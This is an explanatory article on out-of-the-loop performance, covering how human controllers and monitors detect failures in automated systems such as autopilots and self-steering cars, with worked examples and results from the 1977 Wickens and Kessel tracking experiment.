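# Out-of-the-loop performance: how people who supervise automation detect failures and recover from them, from the Wickens and Kessel experiments to driving

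## What it means to be in or out of the control loop

Out-of-the-loop performance is how well people supervise an automatic system that has taken over a task they used to perform by hand. They must watch the system, notice when it fails and step in, as do pilots who fly with an autopilot, operators in refineries and power plants, and drivers of cars that steer themselves. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Experiments on the subject date from the late 1960s. Later writers cite, among others, those by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel at the University of Illinois, who asked whether people notice a change in a system sooner when they steer it themselves or when they watch an autopilot steer it. Noticing is only the first part of dealing with a failure, but evidence about it is often used in place of evidence about the later parts.

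### The control loop

A driver trying to stay in the middle of a lane sees that the car has drifted slightly left, turns the wheel a little to the right, watches the car come back and straightens up. Then a gust of wind or a bend in the road produces a new error, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. The loop is closed because the result of each action feeds into the next one. A driver steering from memory with both eyes shut would be working open-loop and would soon leave the road.

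Driving contains several such loops. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) sorts them by time scale. Steering, braking and accelerating form the innermost loop, which runs over milliseconds to seconds. Manoeuvres such as lane changes take seconds to minutes, and finding the way takes minutes to hours. The experiments on failure detection mostly concern the innermost loop, and they compare controlling with monitoring. In controlling, which the early papers called the manual mode, people operate the system by hand. In monitoring, which those papers called the autopilot mode, they watch an automatic controller operate it and look for failures. Being out of the loop originally meant monitoring in this way, where people still see the errors and the corrections but no longer make the corrections themselves.

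### From controlling to monitoring

The question became practical in the cockpit. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) described a decade in which on-board computers had gradually replaced many of the pilot's traditional functions, in some cases leaving the pilot to supervise. Micalizzi (1981) recounts in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* that designers introduced autopilots to lighten the pilot's workload, assuming that the time saved would go into more important work. Automatic landing made failures more dangerous because a pilot near the ground has little time to correct them. By 1976, Gai and Curry were testing a mathematical model of human failure detection on automatic landing systems.

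Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, describe two options for the designer. The human can work the controls in response to the instruments, or the signals can go straight to an automatic controller that the human supervises. According to Micalizzi, those who wanted the pilot to keep flying expected better vigilance and quicker adaptation when something broke. Their opponents argued that a monitor has attention free for other information, and that automatic systems could be built to do things no human pilot can. Wickens and Kessel proposed that one criterion should be how sensitive the pilot is to malfunctions in each role. They noted that failures are rare, but that one the crew misses or notices late can cause the loss of the aircraft.

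Micalizzi noted that some automation was moving beyond human ability, as in supersonic and eventually hypersonic flight, where manual intervention would no longer be realistic. A pilot might detect a failure at once and still be unable to fly the aircraft manually, so sensitivity to malfunctions cannot be the only criterion.

### Tracking tasks, displays and control order

To study this in the laboratory, researchers used a simple form of steering called a tracking task, in which a person uses a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target. The computer may also push the cursor about at random, much as gusts buffet an aircraft. The task came from manual control theory, which grew out of the work of control engineers during and after the Second World War. According to *Fuzzy Control Strategies in Human Operator and Sport Modeling* (2009), those engineers needed models of how people perform continuous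 military tasks such as following a target with an anti-aircraft gun.

The display determines what the person can see. A pursuit display shows the target and the cursor separately. A compensatory display shows only the difference between them, usually as the distance of a single marker from a fixed reference point. If that marker jumps one centimetre to the right, the viewer cannot tell from the screen whether the target or the cursor moved, as they could with a pursuit display. Some displays also show part of the target's future path, which makes the task a preview task. Ordinary driving is a preview task because the driver sees the road ahead. The choice of display matters a good deal for someone who is only monitoring, because they must rely on the screen alone, without a controller's knowledge of what their own hand has just done.

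We also need to specify the control dynamics, the rule that turns a movement of the stick into a movement of the cursor. Its most important property is its order. *Intermittent Control in Man and Machine* (2014) defines a zero-order system as one in which the stick's position sets the output's position, a first-order system as one in which it sets the output's velocity, and a second-order system as one in which it sets the output's acceleration. If u is the stick position, y is the cursor position and K is a constant, the three rules are y = Ku, dy/dt = Ku and d²y/dt² = Ku. The table applies them to a stick held one unit to the right for three seconds and then allowed to spring back to the centre. The cursor starts at rest, and K is set so that one unit of stick movement gives a position of 1 cm, a velocity of 1 cm per second or an acceleration of 1 cm per second squared.

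| Control order | Cursor after three seconds | Cursor once the stick is back at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (position) | 1 cm to the right | Returns to the start |
| First (velocity) | 3 cm to the right | Stays at 3 cm |
| Second (acceleration) | 4.5 cm to the right | Keeps moving right at 3 cm per second |

To stop the second-order cursor, the person must push the stick the other way for another three seconds, by which time the cursor is 9 cm from where it started. Second-order systems are hard to control because the person has to act on where the cursor is going to be. A car behaves somewhat like this. At a steady speed, the angle of the steering wheel sets how fast the car's heading changes, and the heading sets how fast the car moves sideways across the lane. If a driver turns the wheel and then only straightens it, the car keeps crossing the lane at an angle until the driver steers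 back.

Real systems often mix the orders of control, and so did the one that Wickens and Kessel built, which responded to input partly by velocity and partly by acceleration. They simulated a failure by suddenly shifting the weight towards acceleration, which changed the relation between input and movement. No warning light came on, and the computer made the change only when the tracking error was small, because otherwise the cursor would sometimes have jumped visibly and revealed it. Other experimenters used failures that produce an error visible on the instruments, such as a deviation that pushes a simulated aircraft off its flight path. The word "failure" covers both kinds, but people may well notice one more readily than the other.

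### From detection to recovery

Suppose a car's automatic steering stops following the lane on a gentle bend. The driver first has to notice that something is wrong (detection) and then work out what it is (diagnosis). The system may have switched itself off or lost track of the lane markings, or there may be a strong crosswind that it is about to correct for. In takeover, the driver grips the wheel and overrides or disengages the automation. In corrective control, the driver steers the car back to the middle of the lane without swinging too far the other way. Recovery covers everything after detection. The steps can happen in a different order, since a frightened driver may grab the wheel first and find out why later.

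Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list difficulties that fall at different points along this path. People outside the loop are often slower to respond to a malfunction, may not know which corrective action would stabilise the system, and may have lost, through lack of practice, the manual skill to carry it out. These claims need separate evidence, because a person can be slow to notice a failure and then fly well, or notice it immediately and make things worse.

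Two of the accidents that Kaber and Endsley use as illustrations differ in whether the crew detected the problem in time to recover. In one, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the trouble until the autopilot could no longer cope. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In the other, at Detroit in 1987, a crew began take-off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. They had not checked the settings by hand, and the automatic warning they relied on did not sound, so they did not detect the problem in time. All but one of the people on board died.

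An experiment can measure only how people detect a failure, or it can follow them through diagnosis and recovery. In the task that Wickens and Kessel used in 1977, participants reported a failure by pulling a trigger on the stick, and the computer then restored the normal dynamics, so they didn't have to diagnose the failure or take over. Experiments that include recovery are harder to interpret when they compare people who monitor a system with people who are already controlling it, because only the monitors have to take over. If monitors need longer to bring the system back to safety, part of the extra time may come from getting their hands on the controls, however well they understand the situation.

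### How experimenters score detection

The simplest measure is detection latency, the time from the start of a failure to the person's report of it. A missed failure has no latency, so the average covers only the failures the person caught, and someone who misses all the difficult ones will look quick. Experimenters therefore also count hits (failures the person reports) and false alarms (reports when nothing has failed).

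Continuous tracking has no natural unit for counting the occasions when a false alarm could occur, so Wickens and Kessel defined hits and false alarms by time. They counted a report as a hit if it came within six seconds of the start of a failure, a limit they chose from pretests. They divided the rest of each run into six-second intervals and counted any report in those intervals as a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of failures reported within the limit, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of failure-free intervals.

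Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other. Suppose a session has 20 failures and 100 failure-free intervals. A cautious observer reports 12 of the failures and gives 5 false alarms, for a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. An eager observer reports 18 failures and gives 35 false alarms, for rates of 0.90 and 0.35. The eager observer looks far better on hit rate alone, but may only be more willing to report a failure.

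The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve separates the two possibilities. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as an observer becomes more willing to respond. The area under the curve measures sensitivity, where 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 is perfect. When an experiment yields only one pair of rates, the crudest estimate of the area comes from joining that point by straight lines to the lower-left and upper-right corners of the graph, which gives (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2. This is (1 + 0.60 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.775 for the cautious observer and (1 + 0.90 − 0.35) / 2 = 0.775 for the eager one. The two are equally sensitive and differ only in how much evidence they want before responding. Wickens and Kessel took their areas from published tables, which follow the same logic.

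Sensitivity in turn has to be read together with latency, because evidence of a failure builds up while a person watches, so waiting tends to improve accuracy. For example, an observer might do the same session twice. Told to be quick, they respond after 2 seconds on average, with 12 hits and 20 false alarms, and the area is 0.70. Told to be sure, they take 4 seconds, with 16 hits and 10 false alarms, and the area is 0.85. Detection looks better in the second session if only accuracy is considered, and in the first if only latency is, but the observer has just traded speed for accuracy. A car at 108 km/h travels 60 metres in the extra two seconds. Because of this trade-off, Wickens and Kessel plotted each condition as a point on a graph of accuracy against latency. One way of working is clearly better at detection only if it is faster without being less accurate, or more accurate without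 being slower. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how much speed matters relative to accuracy.

### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

Merat and colleagues trace the phrase "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, which mentions that the controller could be left out of the loop while a computer directed the planes. They credit Endsley and Kiris, and then Kaber and Endsley, with turning the phrase into a formal concept. Endsley and Kiris did so in a 1995 study of people whose automated decision aid failed.

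In that later usage, the out-of-the-loop performance problem is the poorer performance of people who have handed a task to automation and then have to deal with its failure. Kaber and Endsley connect it with lapses of vigilance (failing to observe a change), complacency (trusting the automation too much), loss of situation awareness, and decay of manual skill. Situation awareness is Endsley's term for perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and being able to project it into the near future. Vigilance lapses and complacency mainly affect detection, and skill decay mainly affects corrective control, while a loss of situation awareness could impair any step from detection to corrective control.

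The concept is so broad that it is easy to conflate different findings. For example, Merat and colleagues say in a single sentence that pilots outside the loop were slower to detect changes in control dynamics and also recovered less well. They cite the same references for both findings, the Wickens and Kessel papers of 1979 and 1981 and a later work by Wickens.

Writers also disagree about who counts as out of the loop. Barshi (2024), in an aviation safety magazine, ties being in the loop to direct control of the machine, which would put every monitor outside it. Merat and colleagues use three categories for driving. Drivers are in the loop when they physically control the car and monitor the situation, on the loop when they monitor without physical control, and out of the loop when they are not monitoring, even if their hands are on the wheel. The attentive monitors in the early experiments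 were on the loop under this scheme, so results about them may not apply to a driver who is absorbed in a phone while the car steers itself, and who is therefore out of the loop.

### Partial and conditional driving automation

The usual scale of automation for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. Levels 2 and 3 are the two at which the system both steers and controls speed but a human still has to deal with its failures.

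At Level 2, partial automation, the system handles steering and speed together, while the driver supervises it at all times, watches for objects and events that the system may not recognise, and intervenes whenever necessary. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the whole driving task within set limits, for example in slow motorway traffic. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise, but must be ready to take over when the system asks. The levels describe the role that the manufacturer assigns, regardless of what the person does, so someone reading messages at Level 2 is still defined as the driver.

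A Level 2 driver may get no warning and has to detect the failure unaided, much like the monitors in the tracking experiments. A Level 3 system is supposed to detect its own limits and warn the driver in good time, so the driver mostly has to take over and make corrections, often after minutes of doing something else. SAE International still expects the Level 3 user to notice an evident mechanical fault, such as a broken suspension component, that may not trigger a takeover request.

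Carmakers have lately been moving towards Level 2 systems, which rely more on the driver to detect failures than Level 3 systems do. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes the spread of hands-free systems under the trade name "Level 2+", which SAE's standard classes as Level 2 because it has no fractional levels. BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's facelift of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from the S-Class and EQS. The reasons include high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and liability, which at Level 3 passes to the manufacturer while the system is driving.

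## Theory: why a controller or a monitor might notice a change first

Before reporting any data in 1977, Wickens and Kessel considered how controlling a system and monitoring it might each help a person detect failures. To notice a change, a person needs an expectation of how the system normally behaves and information about how it is behaving now. The person reports a failure when the difference is too large to put down to chance. Controlling may sharpen the expectation and supply extra information, but it also takes effort, and good steering can remove signs of the failure from the screen. Wickens and Kessel thought these effects interacted in such complex ways that no one could predict which role would be better overall.

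### What controlling adds

The expectation comes from an internal model, which is a person's learned knowledge of how the system responds to inputs. For any movement of the stick, the person uses this model to judge what range of cursor movements is normal. Wickens and Kessel expected this range to be narrower for controllers, because they know what input they just made and can compare it with the result. A monitor with a pursuit display sees the cursor move but cannot easily tell whether the autopilot or a simulated gust moved it. The monitor therefore has to accept a wider range of movements as normal, which may include those caused by a moderate change in the dynamics.

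Kessel and Wickens added in *The Internal Model* (1978) that controllers can also run small tests. A driver who suspects ice can touch the brake lightly and see whether the car slows as usual. A monitor has to wait until the automatic controller happens to make an informative input.

Finally, controlling adds proprioceptive information, which is what people feel of their own limb positions, movements and forces. Monitors have only the screen, while controllers can also feel what their hands are doing and relate it to what the screen shows. But unless the controls push back, controllers cannot feel a failure directly. They get no proprioceptive sign of it until they have started to steer differently.

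### How good steering hides a failure

Adapting to a failure removes the visual evidence of it, so the more completely controllers adapt, the more they have to rely on the hand instead of the eye. Suppose the cursor starts to move twice as far for each movement of the stick. A skilled controller soon makes movements half the size, and the cursor stays as close to the target as before, so only the smaller hand movements reveal the failure. A controller who does not adapt sees a larger error on the screen but, according to Wickens and Kessel, gets no new information from the hand. This is a little too simple, since a larger error also calls for larger corrections.

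People may not be good at noticing a change from the feel of their own control movements. Wickens and Kessel cite psychological experiments in which people were less sensitive to proprioceptive information than to visual information, especially when the two conflicted. A controller who has adapted well faces this conflict, because the screen looks normal while the hand is doing something unusual. They also cite J. D. McDonnell's anecdotal observation from 1966 that some people adapted successfully to a change in dynamics without noticing it.

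McDonnell's participants recovered from a failure that they never detected, because adapting to the new dynamics is a form of corrective control. Their response would count as a miss if an experimenter scored only their reports, but as a success if the experimenter scored their steering. People generally complete such adaptations within two to five seconds, according to *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error* (van Ham, Pool and Mulder, 2022). Participants in the 1977 experiment had six seconds to report a failure, so many could have adapted before time ran out.

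Whether controllers are still more likely than monitors to notice a failure depends on how much information they get through the hand. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of noticing a certain failure on the screen within three seconds, while adaptation reduces a controller's chance of noticing it there to 30%. If the controller also has an independent 50% chance of feeling the failure through the hand, the controller's overall chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. If the chance of feeling it is only 10%, the overall chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37%, which is lower than the monitor's.

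### What monitoring adds

A monitor's own skill cannot hide the failure in this way. If the automatic controller keeps responding by the same rule after the system has changed, the error stays on the screen for as long as the failure lasts. If the automatic controller adapts, the monitor loses this advantage, because the display looks normal and the monitor gets no information through the hand.

Monitoring also leaves more attention free. Wickens and Kessel treated looking for failures as an extra task that competes with steering for limited attention. Steering requires people to choose and carry out responses as well as watch, so it should leave less attention for detecting failures. *Detection by Pilots of System Failures during Instrument Landings* (Ephrath and Curry, 1977) reports that pilots in a flight simulator did have the lowest workload when they monitored and the highest when they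 controlled.

However, the workload argument may reverse when people have a second task. The easier of two combined tasks often suffers more because the demanding one captures people's attention. Monitoring is the easier task, so a busy monitor may neglect the display. A busy controller still has to follow the cursor to steer, and the same information can reveal a failure. Wickens and Kessel therefore expected a second task to reduce any advantage monitors had from their lower workload.

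### The change in dynamics, in numbers

The failure in the 1977 experiment shows why a controller has to adapt. Wickens and Kessel described how the cursor responded to the stick with the equation

Y(s) = (1 − a)/s + a/s²

Here 1/s means that the system integrates the stick position over time once (first-order), and 1/s² means that it integrates it twice (second-order). The number a sets the mixture, and the failure raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, which made the system almost purely second-order.

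The table uses the same units and stick movement as the previous section, one unit to the right for three seconds. While the person holds the stick, the cursor's position after t seconds is (1 − a)t + at²/2 centimetres.

| | Normal (a = 0.3) | Failed (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor after one second | 0.85 cm | 0.55 cm |
| Cursor after two seconds | 2.00 cm | 2.00 cm |
| Cursor after three seconds | 3.45 cm | 4.35 cm |
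| Speed once the stick is back at the centre | 0.9 cm per second | 2.7 cm per second |

The failed system is slower to start and much harder to stop. The cursor is first a little behind where it should be and later a little ahead, so the failure is not evident at any single moment.

Engineers describe the same change by imagining that the person moves the stick smoothly from side to side. The cursor moves in the same rhythm but later, and the phase lag expresses this delay in degrees, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. A pure first-order system lags by 90 degrees and a pure second-order system by 180 degrees. At a frequency of 1 radian per second, where one cycle takes about 6.3 seconds, the lag of the mixed system is

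90° + arctan(a/(1 − a))

This gives 90 + 23 = 113 degrees before the failure and 90 + 84 = 174 degrees after it, so the delay grows from about 2.0 to 3.0 seconds. The cursor now reaches its rightmost point almost exactly when the stick is furthest to the left.

### Why the controller has to anticipate

The consequences for the person follow from the crossover model, which the control engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed from experiments on manual tracking. They found that people adjust their steering to the system so that person and system together behave in roughly the same way whatever the system is. If H(s) describes how the person turns the error into stick movements, the model is

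H(s)Y(s) ≈ ω꜀e^(−τs)/s

The person and the controlled system together act like a first-order system with a short delay τ, which comes mainly from the person's reaction time. The model holds near the crossover frequency ω꜀, at which the loop neither enlarges nor reduces a signal. If the controlled system is itself first-order, people can produce this behavior by moving the stick in proportion to the error. If it is second-order, they must also respond to how fast the error is changing, which engineers call generating lead. They have to start correcting before the error becomes large and ease off before it is gone.

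Suppose a controller without this anticipation moves the stick in proportion to the error, with a crossover frequency of about 1 radian per second and a delay of a quarter of a second. The delay adds about 14 degrees of lag, which brings the total to 113 + 14 = 127 degrees before the failure, when the loop is stable, and 174 + 14 = 188 degrees after it. Once the lag passes 180 degrees, a correction arrives so late that it pushes the cursor in the direction the error is already growing. If the controller keeps steering by the old rule, the cursor will swing further and further to either side of the target.

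We can also calculate how the controller's hand movements would have to change to hide the failure completely. The controller would have to multiply the old response by the ratio of the old dynamics to the new, which is (0.7s + 0.3)/(0.1s + 0.9). For very slow movements this ratio is one third. At 1 radian per second it is 0.84, with about 60 degrees of lead, and at 2 radians per second, close to the fastest of the simulated gusts, it is 1.55. A controller who adapted perfectly would therefore make smaller slow movements and larger fast ones, and the cursor would follow the target exactly as before. Nobody adapts this well, but the calculation shows how much the hand movements can differ when the screen looks the same.

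Wickens and Kessel therefore expected the stick to move faster on average after the failure. They noted that it would also move faster if people stopped steering smoothly and switched between full pushes in opposite directions, as some other researchers had proposed. In either case, the person steering could feel the change through their hand.

### Detection as accumulated evidence

Errors can come from gusts or the person's own mistakes as well as from a failure, so one large error is weak evidence of a failure. Wickens and Kessel assumed that people add up noisy evidence over time and respond when the total passes a criterion. Where a person sets the criterion determines how they trade speed for accuracy.

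They added that accuracy should be highest at some intermediate latency. Waiting should help at first, but as people spend longer with the changed system, their internal model starts to adapt to the new dynamics and the difference they are looking for shrinks. Someone who has not noticed the failure after a while may come to accept the failed system as normal.

Gai (1975), in *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, turned the idea of accumulation into a mathematical model of a monitor. The model reached a wider audience through Gai and Curry (1976), in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*. The first of its two stages is a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for estimating the state of a system from noisy measurements. The filter represents the monitor's internal model. It predicts each new display reading from the earlier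 ones, and the residual is the actual reading minus the prediction. While the system is normal, the residuals scatter randomly around zero. After a failure that shifts the readings to one side, the residuals no longer average zero.

The second stage applies a sequential test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. After each observation, Wald's test either accepts one of two hypotheses (here, that the system is normal or that it has failed) or calls for another observation. A monitor, however, has no reason to stop and announce that all is well. Gai therefore reset the running total to zero whenever the evidence favoured normal operation. For failures in the positive direction, the total after observation m is

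λₘ = max(0, λₘ₋₁ + εₘ − θ/2)

where εₘ is the residual, measured in units of its normal spread, and θ is the size of failure that the person is looking for. A second total covers failures in the opposite direction. The model reports a failure when either total passes a threshold, which depends on how many misses and false alarms the person will tolerate. Subtracting θ/2 keeps the total near zero while nothing is wrong.

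For example, let θ be 0.25 and the threshold 7. A failure that shifts the average residual by 1 adds 0.875 to the total at each observation, so detection takes about 8 observations. A shift of 2 is detected in about 4. So the size of the failure multiplied by the detection time should be roughly constant.

Gai tested this on two graduate students who watched a bar move randomly about a line and pressed a button when its average position had shifted. For one student, the mean detection time was 20.9 seconds when the shift was half the standard deviation of the bar's normal movement, and 11.5, 5.2 and 4.2 seconds when it was one, two and three standard deviations. Size multiplied by time was fairly constant over this sixfold range of sizes, at 10.5, 11.5, 10.3 and 12.5. When the shift grew steadily instead of arriving at once, accumulated evidence should have grown with the square of time,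 so a shift that grew six times as fast should have cut the detection time by a factor of about 2.4. The same student's time fell from 12.3 to 5.3 seconds, a factor of 2.3. The results fit accumulation well, but they come from only two people.

The model can also express the differences between the two roles, although it was built for people who only watch. If a monitor's internal model is half as precise as a controller's, the same deviation is half as large relative to the spread that the monitor regards as normal. In the example above, the shift of 1 becomes 0.5, and detection takes about 19 observations instead of 8. As the controller adapted, the visual residuals would shrink, but the hand would supply residuals of its own. Workload can be represented as extra noise. *Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing* (Gai and Curry, 1975) applied the model to people monitoring simulated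 Boeing 707 landings. It increased the noise to allow for attention divided among several instruments, and the predictions agreed well with the measured performance.

But the model in this form suits a steady shift better than a change in control order. A change in order makes the error swing more widely to both sides, so positive and negative residuals would largely cancel out in the total. Van Ham and colleagues used a rule that ignores the direction of the error. Six trained participants controlled a simulated pitch task and pressed a button when they noticed a change in the dynamics. Their reports best matched a rule in which people detect a change once the error, or its rate of change, exceeds 3.9 times its normal standard deviation. The rule predicted detection too early in 9.4% of cases and missed a detection in 11.5%.

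Gai had considered a similar momentary rule for monitors but dropped it because the residual at the moment of detection had no special value. The kind of failure may explain the difference, since a small lasting shift can be detectable without ever producing an extreme error. The later rule's success shows that the visual error alone can predict most of a controller's reports. It doesn't show how much the hand contributes, because a controller who sees an extreme error will usually also move the stick sharply.

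### When monitors should win

In a 1976 chapter that John Micalizzi quotes in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, Curry and Ephrath expected monitors to notice a change sooner than controllers when steering takes considerable attention, when the controller adapts slowly, or when the "control residual" has a low signal-to-noise ratio. The last condition probably means that the change in the controller's own movements is small compared with their normal variation.

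The condition about slow adaptation is consistent with the paradox, in which rapid adaptation was the problem, because adaptation helps detection if people notice the change in their own movements and otherwise harms it. A controller who does not adapt gets no useful information from the hand and sees much the same error as a monitor, but has a higher workload.

In the same year, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, proposed a similar rule for designers (quoted in Gawron, 2019, *Is Something Wrong?*). He thought people should control when the error alone is not informative enough, or when their own inputs help them adapt quickly. They should monitor when their control is noisy, or when steering leaves little time for other displays that could reveal a failure.

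William Rouse offered a simpler version in 1981. He conjectured that controlling helps a person detect a failure if it provides cues that point directly to the failure and workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, he thought, controlling takes attention away from looking for failures. Gawron finds this a very plausible explanation of why controllers did better in the Illinois tracking tasks and monitors did better in simulated landings.

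The conjecture's plausibility is weak evidence for it, because Rouse already knew of both sets of results, and Curry and Ephrath had drawn on earlier experiments by Laurence Young. The conjecture is also difficult to refute unless someone specifies in advance how much workload is too much, because whenever monitors do better, one can say that the controllers were too busy. A proper test has to vary the workload and the available cues separately. Wickens and Kessel varied workload separately from role (controller or monitor) by giving people a second tracking task at two levels of difficulty.

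### What to expect from each type of failure

A change in gain alters how far the cursor moves for a given input but leaves the control order alone. Controllers can often adapt to it quickly and almost completely, and they then depend on noticing that their movements have become larger or smaller. A monitor watching an automatic controller with a fixed rule should detect the change more easily, because the automatic controller does not adapt and the error remains. Very large changes, or a reversal that sends the cursor the wrong way, should be easier for a controller to notice, because old habits immediately produce large errors.

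Controllers should notice an increase in control order sooner than monitors. It forces them to steer in a noticeably different way within a second or two, and in a simple tracking task they should have enough attention left to notice. Monitors have to wait for the visual error to build up. But with a fixed automatic controller nothing reduces that error, so monitors who take their time could be just as accurate or more so. Other work makes the prediction less certain, because it might overload controllers or distract monitors from the screen.

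Monitors should do better than controllers at detecting a slow deviation from the flight path. Wickens and Kessel pointed out that a pilot can correct such a deviation without learning a new way of steering, so the pilot probably feels little of the failure through the stick. A pilot who has to hold the stick slightly to one side could still notice its changed average position, which Wickens and Kessel listed among the possible proprioceptive signs. But if the deviation develops gradually, the hand can adjust just as gradually, and the pilot also has the workload of flying.

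This prediction assumes that the deviation appears on the monitor's instruments. It fails when the autopilot compensates for the problem, as it did on the Boeing 747 over the Pacific. A pilot flying by hand would have had to hold the controls further and further to one side, which would have given them a better chance of noticing the trouble early.

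## The first Wickens and Kessel experiment, and Young's before it

Laurence Young published a direct comparison of controllers and monitors in 1969. According to Wickens and Kessel, he asked people to notice sudden changes in the order or gain of a system during a tracking task. Controllers steered the system, while monitors watched another person's steering on a compensatory display, which shows only the error. The monitors took two to five times as long to detect the changes. From this result, Young argued strongly that people are more sensitive to malfunctions when they actively control the system.

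Young's monitors were at a disadvantage, however, because the person steering adapted to each change and the error on the screen soon shrank again. An autopilot with a fixed rule would not have adapted, so the error would have stayed visible. Young's comparison is therefore closer to a pilot watching a colleague than to one watching an autopilot, and his factor of two to five may not carry over to automation.

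### How a controller might notice a change

Two years before Young's paper, Miller and Elkind proposed a model of how a trained controller detects a change (*The Adaptive Response of the Human Controller to Sudden Changes*, 1967). They changed either the gain or the polarity of a first-order system with a compensatory display. After a change in polarity, pushing the stick to the right moves the marker to the left.

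In the model, controllers predict how the system will respond to each movement of the stick and compare the prediction with what happens. Suppose a push that normally moves the marker at 1 cm per second now moves it at 2 cm per second. A disturbance or a change in the system could have caused the difference, so Miller and Elkind applied signal detection theory to it. Controllers detect a change when the difference passes a threshold, which is higher after larger stick movements. They then identify the change by choosing, from a set of mental models of the system, the one that best explains its recent behaviour. In the example, they would choose a model with doubled gain over one with reversed polarity.

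A monitor with a compensatory display cannot make this comparison, because the screen does not show how the person steering has just moved the stick. In the model, this is a second reason for Young's result, besides the shrinking error.

Detection time also depends on the kind of change. Gawron reports that detection times in Miller and Elkind's experiment varied widely, especially for gain increases and reversals. Miller had found in 1965 that people detect both quickly, and he attributed this to the large errors that build up if they do not.

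Young and his colleagues had meanwhile divided a controller's response to a change into three phases: detecting the change, identifying the new dynamics and modifying their steering to suit them. Van Ham (2021) still uses these phases in *Adaptive Manual Control*. Young's comparison of controllers with monitors concerned only detection.

### Five student pilots and a matched autopilot

By the mid-1970s, a simulated landing study by Arye Ephrath had contradicted Young's result. Monitors detected failures sooner than controllers and missed fewer of them. Ephrath's participants had more to do than Young's, so Wickens and Kessel asked whether workload could explain the disagreement. They also replaced Young's second person with an autopilot that did not adapt. They issued the study as a technical report in 1977. The journal version is Wickens and Kessel (1979), *The Effects of Participatory Mode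 and Task Workload*.

The participants were five right-handed men taking basic flight training at the University of Illinois. Each sat a little over a metre from a small screen and used a spring-centred stick to keep a cursor on a target that moved in two dimensions. The target's path in each dimension was the sum of two slow sine waves, with periods of 12.5 and 20 seconds, so people could partly predict it. Faster, random disturbances also pushed the cursor around. The failure was the change described in the previous section, from mostly first-order to almost purely second-order dynamics.

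The autopilot multiplied the error by a constant and applied the result after a delay. Wickens and Kessel adjusted the delay for each participant until the autopilot's average error matched that participant's own. Otherwise, participants might have found failures easier or harder to detect as monitors merely because the autopilot steered better or worse than they did.

After a failure, the autopilot kept the same rule and delay, although the rule does not suit the failed system. At frequency ω, the remaining first-order part of the failed dynamics keeps the lag below 180 degrees by arctan(ω/9), while a delay of τ seconds adds ωτ to the lag (both in radians). The loop is stable only if arctan(ω/9) is larger than ωτ at the crossover frequency. Since arctan(ω/9) is never more than ω/9, the delay has to be shorter than one ninth of a second, however gently the autopilot steers. Human delays in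 tracking are usually longer than this, and an autopilot with a similar delay would swing the cursor further and further from the target until the failure ended. Monitors would then have had a growing visual signal, which controllers tended to remove by adapting.

### Practice, timing and the second task

Participants attended five sessions and practised in the first two. They steered the failed system once and watched the autopilot steer it once, so they knew what to look for. In two demonstration runs, the letter F appeared on the screen whenever a failure began. They then practised on 20 failures in each role.

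The data came from the last three sessions. Each run lasted 150 seconds and contained four or six failures, or about one every 30 seconds. Wickens and Kessel told participants to detect as many changes as possible as quickly as possible. When a participant pulled the trigger, a T appeared on the screen and the computer returned the system to normal over four seconds. If the participant didn't respond within six seconds, the computer ended the failure. In the pretests, where the system stayed in its failed state, responses peaked about three seconds after a failure and fell to a background level by six seconds.

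In two thirds of the runs, participants had a second task, the Critical Task, which manual control researchers had developed in the 1960s. Participants used a finger of the left hand to keep an unstable marker centred at the bottom of the same screen. Without correction, the marker's distance from the centre doubled about every 1.4 seconds at the easy setting and every 0.7 seconds at the difficult one. Wickens and Kessel asked participants to do this task as well as they could and gave them feedback on it after each run, so any shortage of attention was likely to affect tracking and detection instead.

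The experiment combined two roles with three levels of workload (no second task, an easy one or a difficult one). Each participant encountered 30 failures in each of the six combinations, for a total of 180 each and 900 across all participants.

### Controllers were faster and missed more

All five participants took longer to report failures when they monitored than when they controlled, a difference that Wickens and Kessel reported as significant at p < .001. They described controllers as only slightly less accurate than monitors. The table gives the five participants' average hit and false-alarm rates. The sensitivity values are calculated from these averages with the straight-line formula from the first section, so they differ from the areas that Wickens and Kessel took from published tables.

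| Second task | Role | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Approximate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Controlling | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| None | Monitoring | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Easy | Controlling | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Easy | Monitoring | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Difficult | Controlling | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Difficult | Monitoring | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

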